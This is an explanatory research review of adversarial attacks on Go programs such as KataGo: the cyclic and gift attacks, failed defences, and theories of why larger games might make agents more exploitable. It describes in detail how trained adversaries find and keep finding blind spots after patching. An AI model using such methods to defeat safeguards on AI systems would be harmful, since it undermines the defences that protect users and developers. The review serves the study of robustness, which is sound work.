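These rates make KataGo look more fragile than it is, because a game counted as a failure if KataGo failed even once. Lan and colleagues had to query KataGo about 90,000 times per game on average to find losing moves at 50 simulations. KataGo with 50 simulations probably isn't superhuman, since Wang and colleagues estimated that the network they attacked needs about 128 to reach that level.

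Lan and colleagues found that some of the mistakes came from KataGo's network relying too much on the last move. The network's input includes the most recent moves as well as the board, so adding a stone changes the last move and can cause the network to miss an urgent fight. When they averaged the network's output over two different orders of the same moves, the success rate of single-stone attacks fell from 84% to 58%.

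The main objection is that these positions might never arise in a game. For the altered position to come up with KataGo to move, KataGo would first have had to waste a turn by passing or playing a pointless stone. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't steer a program into the positions they found. Trained adversaries later used the cyclic attack to lead KataGo into a misjudged position through its own choices. Adding stones shows how common misjudgements are near ordinary positions, but it doesn't provide a lower bound on exploitability.

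Lan and colleagues also tried the attack on NoGo, a game with Go's stones and board in which capturing is illegal and a player with no legal move loses. They attacked a network playing without search on a 9×9 board. Because NoGo has no human experts, they checked the mistakes with an older kind of search program, which had lost all 1,000 games against the network. In 10 of 20 games, they found a serious mistake that the weaker program could recognise.

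For comparison, the attack made KataGo's network choose a losing move in 92% of Go games, averaged over six sets of games. The lower figure for NoGo is only weak evidence that a smaller game leaves fewer errors, because the two tests used different networks and different checks on the mistakes, and 20 games are too few for a precise estimate.

The NoGo attack also had fewer chances to succeed, with about 10,000 altered positions per game. The attack on KataGo's network used nearly 130,000 queries per game on average, even though it stopped as soon as it succeeded. If a network made a serious mistake in one of every 10,000 altered positions, independently of the others, an attacker who tried 10,000 positions would find a mistake in 63% of games, and one who tried 100,000 would find one in almost every game. A larger board could therefore produce more successful attacks even if the network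 judged each position just as well.

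## Can defensive training or a different network remove the weakness?

If KataGo misjudges large rings because self-play rarely produces them, more practice with rings might remove the weakness. Tseng and colleagues tested this defence and two others. The original cyclic adversary won few or no games against the defended programs, but adversaries retrained against those programs won often. How the defences failed matters to the question of game size, because we could learn little about large games in general from a weakness that a little practice could remove.

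### Practice with ring positions

KataGo's developers tried the simplest defence first. From December 2022, they started 0.08% of the program's self-play games from hand-made positions based on the cyclic attack. The results of these games trained KataGo's value head to recognise rings in danger. Go players online found other ring positions that KataGo misjudged, and the developers added those, which raised the share to a few tenths of a percent.

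Training KataGo on games from ring positions took very little computation. Tseng and colleagues estimate that KataGo's training used about 10,400 GPU-days between December 2022 and December 2023. If these games took as much computation as other games, they accounted for about 10 to 50 of those GPU-days.

The original adversary stopped winning after several hundred million training steps, but retrained adversaries did much better. Each one in the table started from an earlier cyclic adversary, and the second column gives only its additional training. The last two rows are for the other defences, described below.

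| Defended program | Adversary's additional training (GPU-days) | Adversary's win rate, 4,096 visits | Adversary's win rate, 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 1,155 | 47% | – |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 1,098 | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 293 | 75% | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 1,005 | 59% | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 409 | – | 78% |

In February 2024, KataGo's developers added positions from the adversary that had beaten the December network to KataGo's training. By May, that adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%. But a new adversary, which builds bigger and longer rings, won 75% of games against the May network. It was still improving when Tseng and colleagues stopped its training to save computation.

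Wu, KataGo's developer, argues that self-play leaves many flaws in how the network handles ring fights because these fights vary so much. A ring may be large or small, with or without an eye, and the group inside it may be safe, dead or undecided. He thinks each adversary learns to exploit one or two of these flaws.

People can also still use the attack. *Positional adversarial training*, a page on the research team's website, reports that Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to copy the attack on the December network when it was searching with 512 visits. When he copied the later adversary's bigger rings, he beat the same network after two failed attempts, even though it was searching with 4,096 visits.

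### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues also trained an adversary from an early checkpoint that had not yet learned to use rings, to encourage a different attack. It won 91% of games against the December 2023 network playing with 512 visits, eight times as many as that network needs to be superhuman. The adversary's total training took 6% as much computation as the victim's.

The trick depends on the rule against repeating a whole-board position:

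1. The adversary builds a group inside KataGo's territory that correct play would capture.
2. KataGo has a single stone beside this group. For no good reason it adds a second, and the adversary captures both by playing one stone.
3. KataGo would now like to capture that one stone. But this would recreate the board from just before it added the second stone, so the rule forbids it.
4. The adversary uses its next turn to complete a second eye, which makes the group permanently safe.

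In one sample game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98% by move 24. It first offered the adversary two stones at move 206, which was harmless then, and repeated the offer several times. The offer at move 344 saved one of the adversary's groups, and another at move 366 decided the game.

KataGo's network takes as input which moves the repetition rule forbids. Wu found that its predictions in these positions stay the same whichever repetition rule is in force. The rule hardly ever matters, and similar shapes occur in ordinary games where the gift does no harm. He suspects that the network has learned a general pattern that fails in this one case.

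The gift weakness was easier to fix than the ring problem. The adversary's win rate fell sharply when KataGo searched more, because the bad outcome is only two or three moves away. After KataGo's developers added gift positions to its training, the adversary lost all 200 test games against the May 2024 network. Pelrine's gift attack worked only against KataGo without search, and his attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed.

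### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Hand-made positions cover only attacks that are already known. Tseng and colleagues' second defence instead alternated between training the victim and training the adversary, starting with the original KataGo network and the original cyclic adversary. In each round, the victim played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its general skill. When the victim's results stopped improving, the researchers froze it and trained the adversary to beat it.

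With 256 visits, the victim soon won more than 95% of games against each new adversary and kept beating the older ones. In the first round, its win rate levelled off after 14 GPU-days. But the win rate rarely reached 100%, even though the adversaries played Go very badly apart from their one attack.

After nine rounds, the last adversary still won 59% of games against the final victim at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Its rings enclose a small, compact group, while earlier adversaries used very large inner groups or set up several repeating captures. A person would see these as variations on one idea, and the same defence works against all of them, but the victim seems to have learned each variation separately.

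The last adversary used 26% as much training compute as its victim, but both totals include the compute used to train the adversaries from the first eight rounds, which the attacker built on and the defender trained against. The final round of attack took only 1,005 GPU-days, less than 4% of the victim's total, but an outsider couldn't have started that round without the earlier adversaries.

Tseng and colleagues therefore trained two more adversaries without access to the intermediate victims. One, which builds long rings, won 81% of games at 512 visits with 5% of the victim's compute. It threatens to cut the ring at a joint that is normally safe. KataGo protects the joint by filling one of the ring's last liberties, and the adversary captures the whole ring on its next move. The other adversary won 91% at 512 visits after 211 GPU-days of additional training. Neither won more than 5% at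 4,096 visits.

The later rounds of defence may have achieved little because the attacks were too weak. In rounds five, six and eight, the adversaries never progressed beyond victims with 16 or 32 visits, so the next victim had little to learn from them. Throughout the ninth round, the victim won about 97% of its training games against the adversary.

### Replacing the network

Wu's explanation of the ring weakness suggested that KataGo's convolutional network might be the cause. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network designed for images. The transformer divides the board into patches of 2×2 points, and in every layer each patch can use information from any other patch, however far away.

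The transformer trained from scratch through self-play for 563 GPU-days. It learned more slowly than a convolutional network and needed much more search to play well, but with 65,536 visits it reached about the level of the best professionals. According to *Vision transformer*, another page on the team's website, it beat Yilun Yang and split two games with Ryan Li, losing one after going wrong in a notoriously complicated corner opening. KataGo's developers had addressed the same problem with hand-made training positions, so that method may work better for a single opening than for a large family of ring fights.

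The original cyclic adversary won 2.5% of games against this transformer at 512 visits, despite never having trained against one. After 409 GPU-days of retraining, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the transformer with a cyclic attack at that level of search.

A program can have the ring weakness without a convolutional network. The retrained adversary also beat a small convolutional network that Tseng and colleagues had trained for comparison, so it wasn't exploiting something peculiar to transformers. But they used only one transformer design, with 16 layers, and don't rule out that a much deeper one would do better. They think self-play is the most likely remaining cause.

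The transformer and the comparison network both became more vulnerable to the original adversary as they became stronger. A larger game can't be the reason, because the game and board size stayed the same. The stronger versions weren't necessarily more exploitable overall, since a weak player loses to almost any competent opponent and the original adversary specialises in a trap for strong players. But better ordinary play didn't gradually remove the flaw. The comparison network became vulnerable at a lower skill level than the transformer, which suggests that transformers may be slightly more robust.

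### Mixing the two kinds of network

Mixing convolutional and transformer layers may help more. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested such a network, ResTNet, in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*. It repeats a sequence of two convolutional blocks and one transformer block, so it can analyse local fights and then combine information from across the board.

In a 19×19 Go experiment, ResTNet and an ordinary convolutional network trained on the same million games between strong amateurs. Each network then played the cyclic adversary 30 times from each of 24 positions taken from the adversary's games against KataGo, all with a ring already on the board. The adversary won 70% of games against the convolutional network and 24% against ResTNet.

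The design of the network therefore matters, though part of the gain may come from ResTNet being a better player overall. It won 61% of games against a set of older KataGo networks, compared with 54% for the convolutional network. More importantly, Ju and colleagues didn't retrain the adversary against ResTNet. Tseng and colleagues' transformer also did well against the original adversary, but then lost most of its games to the retrained one.

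The convolutional network learned from human games, without self-play, and still lost most games from ring positions, so self-play can't be the only way to acquire the weakness. Large rings are presumably rare in games between people too, and a shortage of examples would explain both cases.

### How much harder the attacks became

The defences did make some attacks harder to train. The original adversary learned to win 94% of games against the undefended KataGo at 4,096 visits. With slightly more training than that took, the long-ring adversary won only 4% against the program hardened by nine rounds of defence at the same level of search, though one unlucky run could account for some of this difference.

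An attacker who already has a good adversary needs much less compute. Beating the May 2024 network, for example, took 293 GPU-days. Extra search helped the defended programs more than it had the original KataGo. But against the strongest adversaries, every defended program needed more extra search to start winning than it needed to beat a copy of itself whose search was held fixed, so search was an inefficient way to correct the flaw.

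Blocking a known attack takes relatively little compute. Over the nine rounds, training the victim took 282 GPU-days in total, while training the adversaries took 5,114, about 18 times as much. Defense is still difficult because each fix covers the last attack and the attacker can choose the next one.

### KataGo in 2026

All of these results are for networks from 2022 to 2024, and KataGo has changed a great deal since then. According to its public training log, KataGo released its first transformer networks in July 2026 and began using them for self-play in late August. By autumn its highest-rated network was a transformer. In September the developers wrote that training problems were probably still limiting these networks.

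The log has no results on how the new networks handle rings. Its ratings come from games between KataGo networks, so they might not reflect a blind spot that all of them share. It is unclear whether anyone has trained an adversary against a network from 2025 or 2026. Tseng and colleagues' experiment suggests that switching to a transformer won't remove the weakness by itself. But KataGo's transformers are much stronger than theirs and, if the developers have kept the ring positions in the training, have been trained on far more rings.

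In July 2026, the top professional Shin Jin-seo beat KataGo in an official game with a two-stone handicap, a South Korean newspaper reported (천, 2026, *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*). Shin appears to have won by playing well rather than by using the cyclic attack, so the game offers some evidence about KataGo's ordinary play. Pelrine had used that attack to beat an earlier version even after giving it nine stones.

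### From Go to other AI systems

Tseng and colleagues chose Go partly because they expected robustness to be easy to achieve there. Go programs play far better than people. An attacker can only make legal moves, whereas someone attacking an image classifier or a chatbot has many more options. Go is already a contest, so playing well and resisting attacks should not conflict. The defenders also knew which attack they had to stop, and people can explain that attack to a novice.

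Tseng and colleagues also propose a standard that could apply outside games. A system is "human-robust" if a person of ordinary skill, without hindsight, could never take over a decision and reliably do much better. None of the defended programs meets this standard, because an amateur would capture the group inside the ring in time. They conclude that superhuman average performance and simple defences won't be enough to make other systems robust, and that open-ended tasks will probably be harder than Go.

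One objection is that Go may be a harder case than it looks. Each turn offers few legal moves, but a game lasts hundreds of turns, so an adversary has plenty of time to prepare a trap. If Wu is right about the variety of ring fights, the number of possible attacks is enormous even though the rules are simple. The victim in these experiments also stays frozen, whereas the operator of a real system could watch for repeated losses and update it. Tseng and colleagues suggest this defence for future work.

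Perhaps only perfect players avoid a trade-off between skill and robustness. After nine rounds of defensive training, KataGo was about 107 Elo points weaker in ordinary play, a small loss for a program so far above human level. Some of that loss may have occurred because Tseng and colleagues switched off some training features to simplify the experiment.

Another objection is that nobody has yet trained a Go program for robustness on a large scale. KataGo's developers used ring positions in well under 1% of games, and the nine rounds of defence added only 1.3% to the victim's original training compute. Tseng and colleagues think training against a large enough collection of attacks might work, and they also suggest methods that train against many different strategies instead of a single opponent.

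The evidence convinces me that skill doesn't automatically make a program robust, but it is much weaker evidence that Go programs can't be made robust.

The main obstacle to a larger test is the compute needed to find attacks. If developers used 10% of KataGo's original training compute on defence and the 18-to-1 ratio of attack to defence compute held, the adversaries would need about 39,000 GPU-days, nearly twice what it took to train KataGo.

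## Why might complexity raise exploitability, and what else could explain the pattern?

One reason to expect agents to be more exploitable in larger games is that training covers only a tiny share of the possible positions. The agent has to generalise to the rest, and sometimes it will generalise badly. A longer game with more choices also gives an attacker more chances to reach a position where the agent makes a mistake.

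### The coverage argument

The KataGo network that lost to the original cyclic attack had learned from 2.90 billion training examples. Even if each had been a different full-size position, they would cover only about one in 10¹⁶¹ of the legal positions. But the same number of examples would cover only one in 30 trillion positions on a 7×7 board, where KataGo seems to play almost perfectly. Low coverage alone therefore doesn't make a program exploitable. The program also has to generalise badly in positions that an opponent can reach.

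An invented model shows how the number of chances could matter. Suppose a program misplays one position in 1,000, independently of the others, and any mistake loses the game. The program has to make n decisions, and before each one the attacker can choose between k lines that lead to different positions. The attacker knows which positions the program misplays, so the program loses if there is at least one among the n × k positions on offer. The chance of that is

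1 − 0.999ⁿᵏ.

The first three rows of the table use this formula. The others each change one assumption.

| Decisions | Lines at each | Change to the model | Chance that the program loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | None | 2% |
| 150 | 1 | None | 14% |
| 150 | 10 | None | 78% |
| 150 | 10 | The program misplays only one position in 10,000 | 14% |
| 150 | 10 | The attacker can punish only one mistake in ten | 14% |
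| 150 | 1 | All positions are unfamiliar, and the program misplays one in 100 | 78% |
| 150 | 1 | The program loses only after two mistakes | 1% |

### Which assumptions matter

The expected number of errors an attacker can exploit is the number of positions the attacker can reach multiplied by the program's error rate, so a tenfold drop in the error rate cancels a tenfold increase in positions. The coverage argument therefore requires the error rate to fall more slowly than the number of positions grows. That isn't guaranteed, because developers usually train programs for longer on larger games, which can lower the error rate.

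The error rate also varies within a game. Neumann and Gros, in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, counted how often AlphaZero-style programs visited each position during training. The frequencies followed Zipf's law, so the thousandth most common position came up very roughly a thousandth as often as the most common one. Most positions came up only once. In Connect Four, the value head's errors grew as positions became rarer, even though the rarer positions were much easier for a conventional solver.

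This supports the coverage argument but not the constant error rate. An attacker can steer the game towards unfamiliar positions, where the program is weakest. In the model, a program that misplays one familiar position in 10,000 loses 1.5% of games that stay in familiar positions for all 150 decisions. If it misplays one unfamiliar position in 100, an attacker who keeps it in such positions for all 150 decisions wins 78% of games, even though the game is the same size.

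The shape of the game tree also affects how errors vary. Neumann and Gros found that beyond a certain size, larger networks became worse at checkers and at Oware, a board game in which players capture seeds. Both games tend to end with few pieces left, so the same late positions come up often. In Oware, the larger networks evaluated these positions more accurately but evaluated the more important opening positions less accurately.

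Mistakes aren't independent. KataGo misjudges a family of positions that contain a ring of stones, probably for one underlying reason. Adding decisions to a game doesn't help an attacker if none of them can involve a ring. Board size could still matter as a threshold, because the ring and the stones surrounding it have to fit.

Some mistakes do much more damage than others. Kujur, who attacked players by deleting their legal options, also tested two games without cards. In a chase across a grid with 149 situations, deleting well-chosen options did 1.9 times as much damage as deleting random ones. In a resource-collecting game with 18,604 situations, it did only 1.4 times as much. Kujur suggests that many situations in the second game matter about equally, so there is less to gain from choosing carefully. These tests didn't measure exploitability, but targeting gave the attacker less of an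 advantage in the larger game.

Finally, the model assumes that the attacker already knows where the mistakes are. An attacker who has to test positions at random needs about 1,000 tests on average to find a mistake, whatever the size of the game, although each test may take longer in a long game. So the model predicts that larger games are more likely to contain a losing line, not that the line is easier to find. In real games, the number of reachable positions multiplies with each move the attacker chooses and soon far exceeds 1,500. Unless the error rate is extremely low, a losing line almost certainly exists even in games much smaller than Go, and making the game larger barely raises that probability.

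### Cycles in random games

Game theory gives another reason to expect agents to be more exploitable in larger games. Suppose two players take turns switching to the best reply to each other's current strategy. If the number of strategies is finite, they must eventually either reach a pair of strategies where neither can do better by switching, or cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors.

Karelas, Lugosi and Zhang (2026), in *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games*, study games with random payoffs. In a zero-sum game with n strategies for each player, the chance that any stable pair of strategies exists is (n!)²/(2n − 1)!. This is two thirds for two strategies but only about 1 in 9,000 for ten. For large n, the expected number of best-response cycles is about half the natural logarithm of n, and the length of the longest cycle grows roughly with the square root of n.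 Going from 100 strategies to 10,000 about doubles the expected number of cycles and makes the longest about ten times as long.

Cycles make learning harder. According to *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games* (2017), the relative size of cycles and stable pairs explains over 75% of the variation in how often several learning methods fail to converge.

But the payoffs in Go aren't random, and because Go has no hidden information or chance events, it has at least one stable pair on a board of any size. The structure of the payoffs also affects whether best replies reach a stable pair. Karelas and colleagues show that they always do if the two players always receive the same payoff, however many strategies there are.

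### The spinning-top hypothesis

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) argues that the strategies in games people enjoy form the shape of a spinning top. Height represents skill, and width represents how many strategies of similar skill beat each other in cycles. The top is widest at middling skill and narrows towards both perfect play and deliberate losing. If strong programs are near the upper tip, few opponents should be able to beat them by exploiting their style.

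In the simplest version, all strategies fall into layers. Every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one, so cycles occur only within a layer. From top to bottom, the layers get larger and then smaller.

Real games aren't this tidy, so Czarnecki and colleagues use Nash clustering. They take a sample of players, record how each does against every other, and find the equilibrium of a game in which each side chooses one player from the sample. The players chosen with nonzero probability in that equilibrium form the first cluster. They then remove those players and repeat with the rest. A large cluster indicates many cycles at that level of skill. Each cluster as a whole at least breaks even against any later one, but an individual player can lose to someone in a later cluster.

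They also prove that large games can contain enormous cycles of strategies, in which each strategy beats the next and the last beats the first. In Go, each player can fill half of the board, 180 points, in any order. There are more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible orders, so each player can use the order to signal an identity number. Both players then consult a shared table that lists who should win for each pair of numbers, and the designated loser resigns. The table can contain any pattern of results, including a cycle of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. For noughts and crosses, a similar argument guarantees any pattern among only 47 strategies.

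Czarnecki and colleagues place these absurd ways to play in the wide middle of the spinning top. So a larger game may have a far wider middle without having a wider tip. In noughts and crosses, the guaranteed cycle length fell rapidly when Czarnecki and colleagues considered only players that searched further ahead.

### The evidence for spinning tops

Czarnecki and colleagues found the predicted shape in all nine game settings they tested, including Connect Four, 3×3 Hex, and Go on 3×3 and 4×4 boards. For most of these games, they created about 2,000 players from standard search programs, varied how far each looked ahead, made some try to lose, and removed duplicates. This is a tiny sample, since noughts and crosses alone has more than 10⁵⁶⁷ strategies that differ in behaviour. None of the sampled players was trained to beat a particular opponent.

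The exception was StarCraft II, for which Czarnecki and colleagues used 900 agents from the training of DeepMind's AlphaStar. Some were exploiters, trained to find weaknesses in other agents, and the cycles began to emerge as exploiters joined the population. The researchers caution that the result describes AlphaStar's population more than StarCraft itself.

The hypothesis didn't fit Blotto, in which players divide troops between battlefields, or Kuhn poker, a tiny card game. Their clusters kept growing with skill instead of shrinking. The hypothesis is therefore of little use for understanding poker, where strong players have to randomise.

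Human games show a similar pattern. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found the spinning-top shape in games from two chess servers. *JiangJun* (2023) found it in more than 10,000 online games of xiangqi (Chinese chess), with the most cycles at intermediate ratings. But few people spend months learning to beat a single opponent, so these records probably contain few specialised attackers.

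A small sample of players can also miss cycles that exist in the game. *The Network HHD* (2020) gives the example of three players who are each randomly assigned rock, paper or scissors. Their results contain no cycle in 21 of the 27 possible cases, even though the game is entirely cyclic. *The Almost Sure Evolution of Hierarchy Among Similar Competitors* (2024) shows that cycles also account for a smaller share of the differences in competitors' results as the competitors become more alike. A trained adversary plays very differently from top players, who may form few cycles because they have learned to play in similar ways, even if strong play does not rule cycles out.

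### Do the Go attacks refute it?

*Human games*, a page on the research team's website, describes a novice's win over the cyclic adversary. The adversary beats KataGo and KataGo would beat the novice, so the three form a cycle. If the stronger side of each pairing always wins, the equilibrium for a sample of just these three gives them equal weight, and Nash clustering puts the novice in the same cluster as KataGo. If a perfect player who beats all three joins the sample, that player forms the first cluster alone and the others drop to the second.

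The attacks are therefore compatible with a narrow tip, as long as KataGo is some way below it. They also don't contradict the original Go measurements, which included no trained adversaries and no boards larger than 4×4. But they refute the more practical claim that a superhuman program is close enough to the tip to be safe from weak players.

Czarnecki and colleagues argue that a program needs fewer varied opponents as it gets stronger, because there are fewer styles left to cover. In their simulations, training cycled between strategies when the population of opponents was small, but nearly always reached the best strategies when the population was above a critical size. Tseng and colleagues' results with KataGo count against their prediction. KataGo was already superhuman when its nine rounds of defensive training began, and it still lost to new variations of the cyclic attack.

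Defenders of the hypothesis could reply that any exploitable program must be below the tip. That may be true, but if it is true by definition, no attack could count against the hypothesis. A better test would add trained adversaries to the sample in a solved game such as Connect Four, where a solver can measure how close each victim is to perfect play.

### Distance from perfect play

Size might matter only because larger games are harder to play perfectly. If so, players equally far from perfect play should be about equally exploitable on any board, and a perfect player should not be exploitable even in a huge game. The second prediction is true by definition, and Takizawa's Othello program is an example of such a player. It looks up its moves in a table of results while more than 36 squares are empty, then switches to a conventional program that can calculate the rest of the game exactly.

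Testing the rest of the prediction requires a measure of distance from perfect play that doesn't already include exploitability, such as the share of moves that match a perfect solver's. Kong and colleagues found that an AlphaZero-style Connect Four player matched the solver on 78.5% of moves in its own games, but on 33 of 56 positions reached by random moves. Its first mismatch usually came within the first two moves. Some mismatches may not affect who wins, because the solver also ranks quicker wins and slower losses higher. When they added the solver's answers to the training, the figures rose to 84.9% and 43 of 56, so training can change an agent's distance from perfect play in the same game.

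Average accuracy can't be the whole explanation, though. KataGo is surely closer to perfect play than an amateur on most moves, yet it fails to defend the ring, which an amateur would do. One serious mistake that an opponent can reliably reach makes an agent more exploitable than many small mistakes do.

### Properties that local rules miss

Another explanation is that programs fail where the right judgement depends on many distant parts of the position at once. Parity in Nim is an example, and if Wu is right, counting liberties around a large ring in Go is another. If this explanation is correct, a small game with this property could be harder for programs than a large game without it, just as Nim seems to be harder than Connect Four.

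Garrido Merchán's hand-built networks give a rough measure of how often general rules fail in a game. For six small games, a language model wrote general rules and then a table of corrections for positions where the rules failed. Nim needed no corrections, because the language model could write the parity rule directly into the network. Small Connect Four has the most positions of the other five games but needed the fewest corrections, at 7.2 per 1,000 positions. Noughts and crosses needed 17.7, small Othello 47.3, Dots and Boxes 135.8, and Wythoff's game, a relative of Nim, 890. The correction rate therefore didn't rise with the size of the game, though it partly depends on which rules the language model wrote, and better rules could lower it.

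Nim is also evidence that a short rule can be hard to learn from self-play. Whether this difficulty makes a player exploitable depends partly on search. *Exploring Parity Challenges in Reinforcement Learning through Curriculum Learning with Noisy Labels* (2023) points out that a chess or Go network doesn't always have to learn parity, because search can often find the best move without it. The most dangerous flaws should therefore be those whose consequences lie too many moves ahead for the search to reach, as with the cyclic attack.

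A failure to connect distant parts of the board could explain the cyclic attack, but it doesn't fit the gift attack well. The gift attack depends on a rare local exception instead of a ring of stones, and *Beyond the Board*, an article from the research organisation FAR AI, describes it as a qualitatively new weakness. A shortage of relevant training examples could explain both attacks.

### Self-play or a search for equilibrium

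If training method is the main cause, in a game of fixed size, methods that aim for an equilibrium should produce less exploitable players than ordinary self-play does. The difference should be largest in games that require randomising. The results from limit hold'em and phantom tic-tac-toe fit this prediction.

Training against a population of opponents should help for a similar reason, and it seems to in the fighting game *Street Fighter*. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that two population methods made agents harder for a trained exploiter to beat. But people could still beat the trained agents fairly consistently by defending and throwing well-timed low kicks.

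The effects of method and game size are hard to separate because a method that suits a small game may not suit a larger one. *Robust Deep Monte Carlo Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2025) tested a neural version of the poker algorithm CFR with several additions meant to make training more reliable. One of them mixes in extra exploration. Removing it lowered the error score from 0.172 to 0.0628 in a game with 12 information sets, but the addition helped in games with 936 or more. If an experiment used the same settings for every game size, researchers could therefore mistake the effect of a badly chosen setting for an effect of size.

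### Room for error

Games also differ in how often one mistake changes the result. *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) recounts that checkers is a draw under perfect play, whereas Hex has no draws and the first player can always win. A player in a drawn position can often make a slightly inferior move and still draw. If this margin matters, players should be less exploitable in games with many draws, which might help explain why the early attack on a chess program failed. In the last row of the toy model, requiring two mistakes instead of one cuts the chance of losing from 14% to 1%.

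The model exaggerates the protection from draws, because one bad enough move can turn a draw into a loss. This protection also depends on the size of the mistake. Researchers could allow draws in Go without changing the board by setting White's bonus to a whole number of points. That might save a program that would otherwise lose by half a point, but not one that loses a ring of several dozen stones. Room for error could help explain a difference between chess and Go, but it probably has little to do with the cyclic attack.

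### Attacker effort

Where nobody can compute a best response, differences in measured exploitability between games may partly reflect how strong the attacks were. If so, measured exploitability should rise with the compute spent on attacks. If attackers put the same effort into every game, agents should look less exploitable in larger games even if they aren't. This error can be large. The adversary that learned almost nothing for hundreds of GPU-days later began to win, so a shorter attack would have made its target look much safer than it was.

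A study of text classifiers suggests that attack strength also matters during defensive training. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measures how much compute it takes, including the search for attacks to train on, to train classifiers until a strong attack succeeds no more than 10% of the time. On the main task, spam detection, the estimated exponent was 0.60, so a classifier with ten times the original training compute needs about four times as much defensive compute. Larger models therefore needed less defensive compute relative to their original training compute. But when the classifiers trained against a weaker attack, none reached the target at any size.

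These results come from making the model larger while keeping the task the same, so they don't show what happens when the game gets larger. But they show that an experiment on game size would need to control for the size of the victim's network as well as the attacker's effort.

Attacker effort can't explain every difference in measured exploitability. In limit hold'em, researchers computed the exact best response to each program, so the large differences in exploitability must come from the programs themselves.
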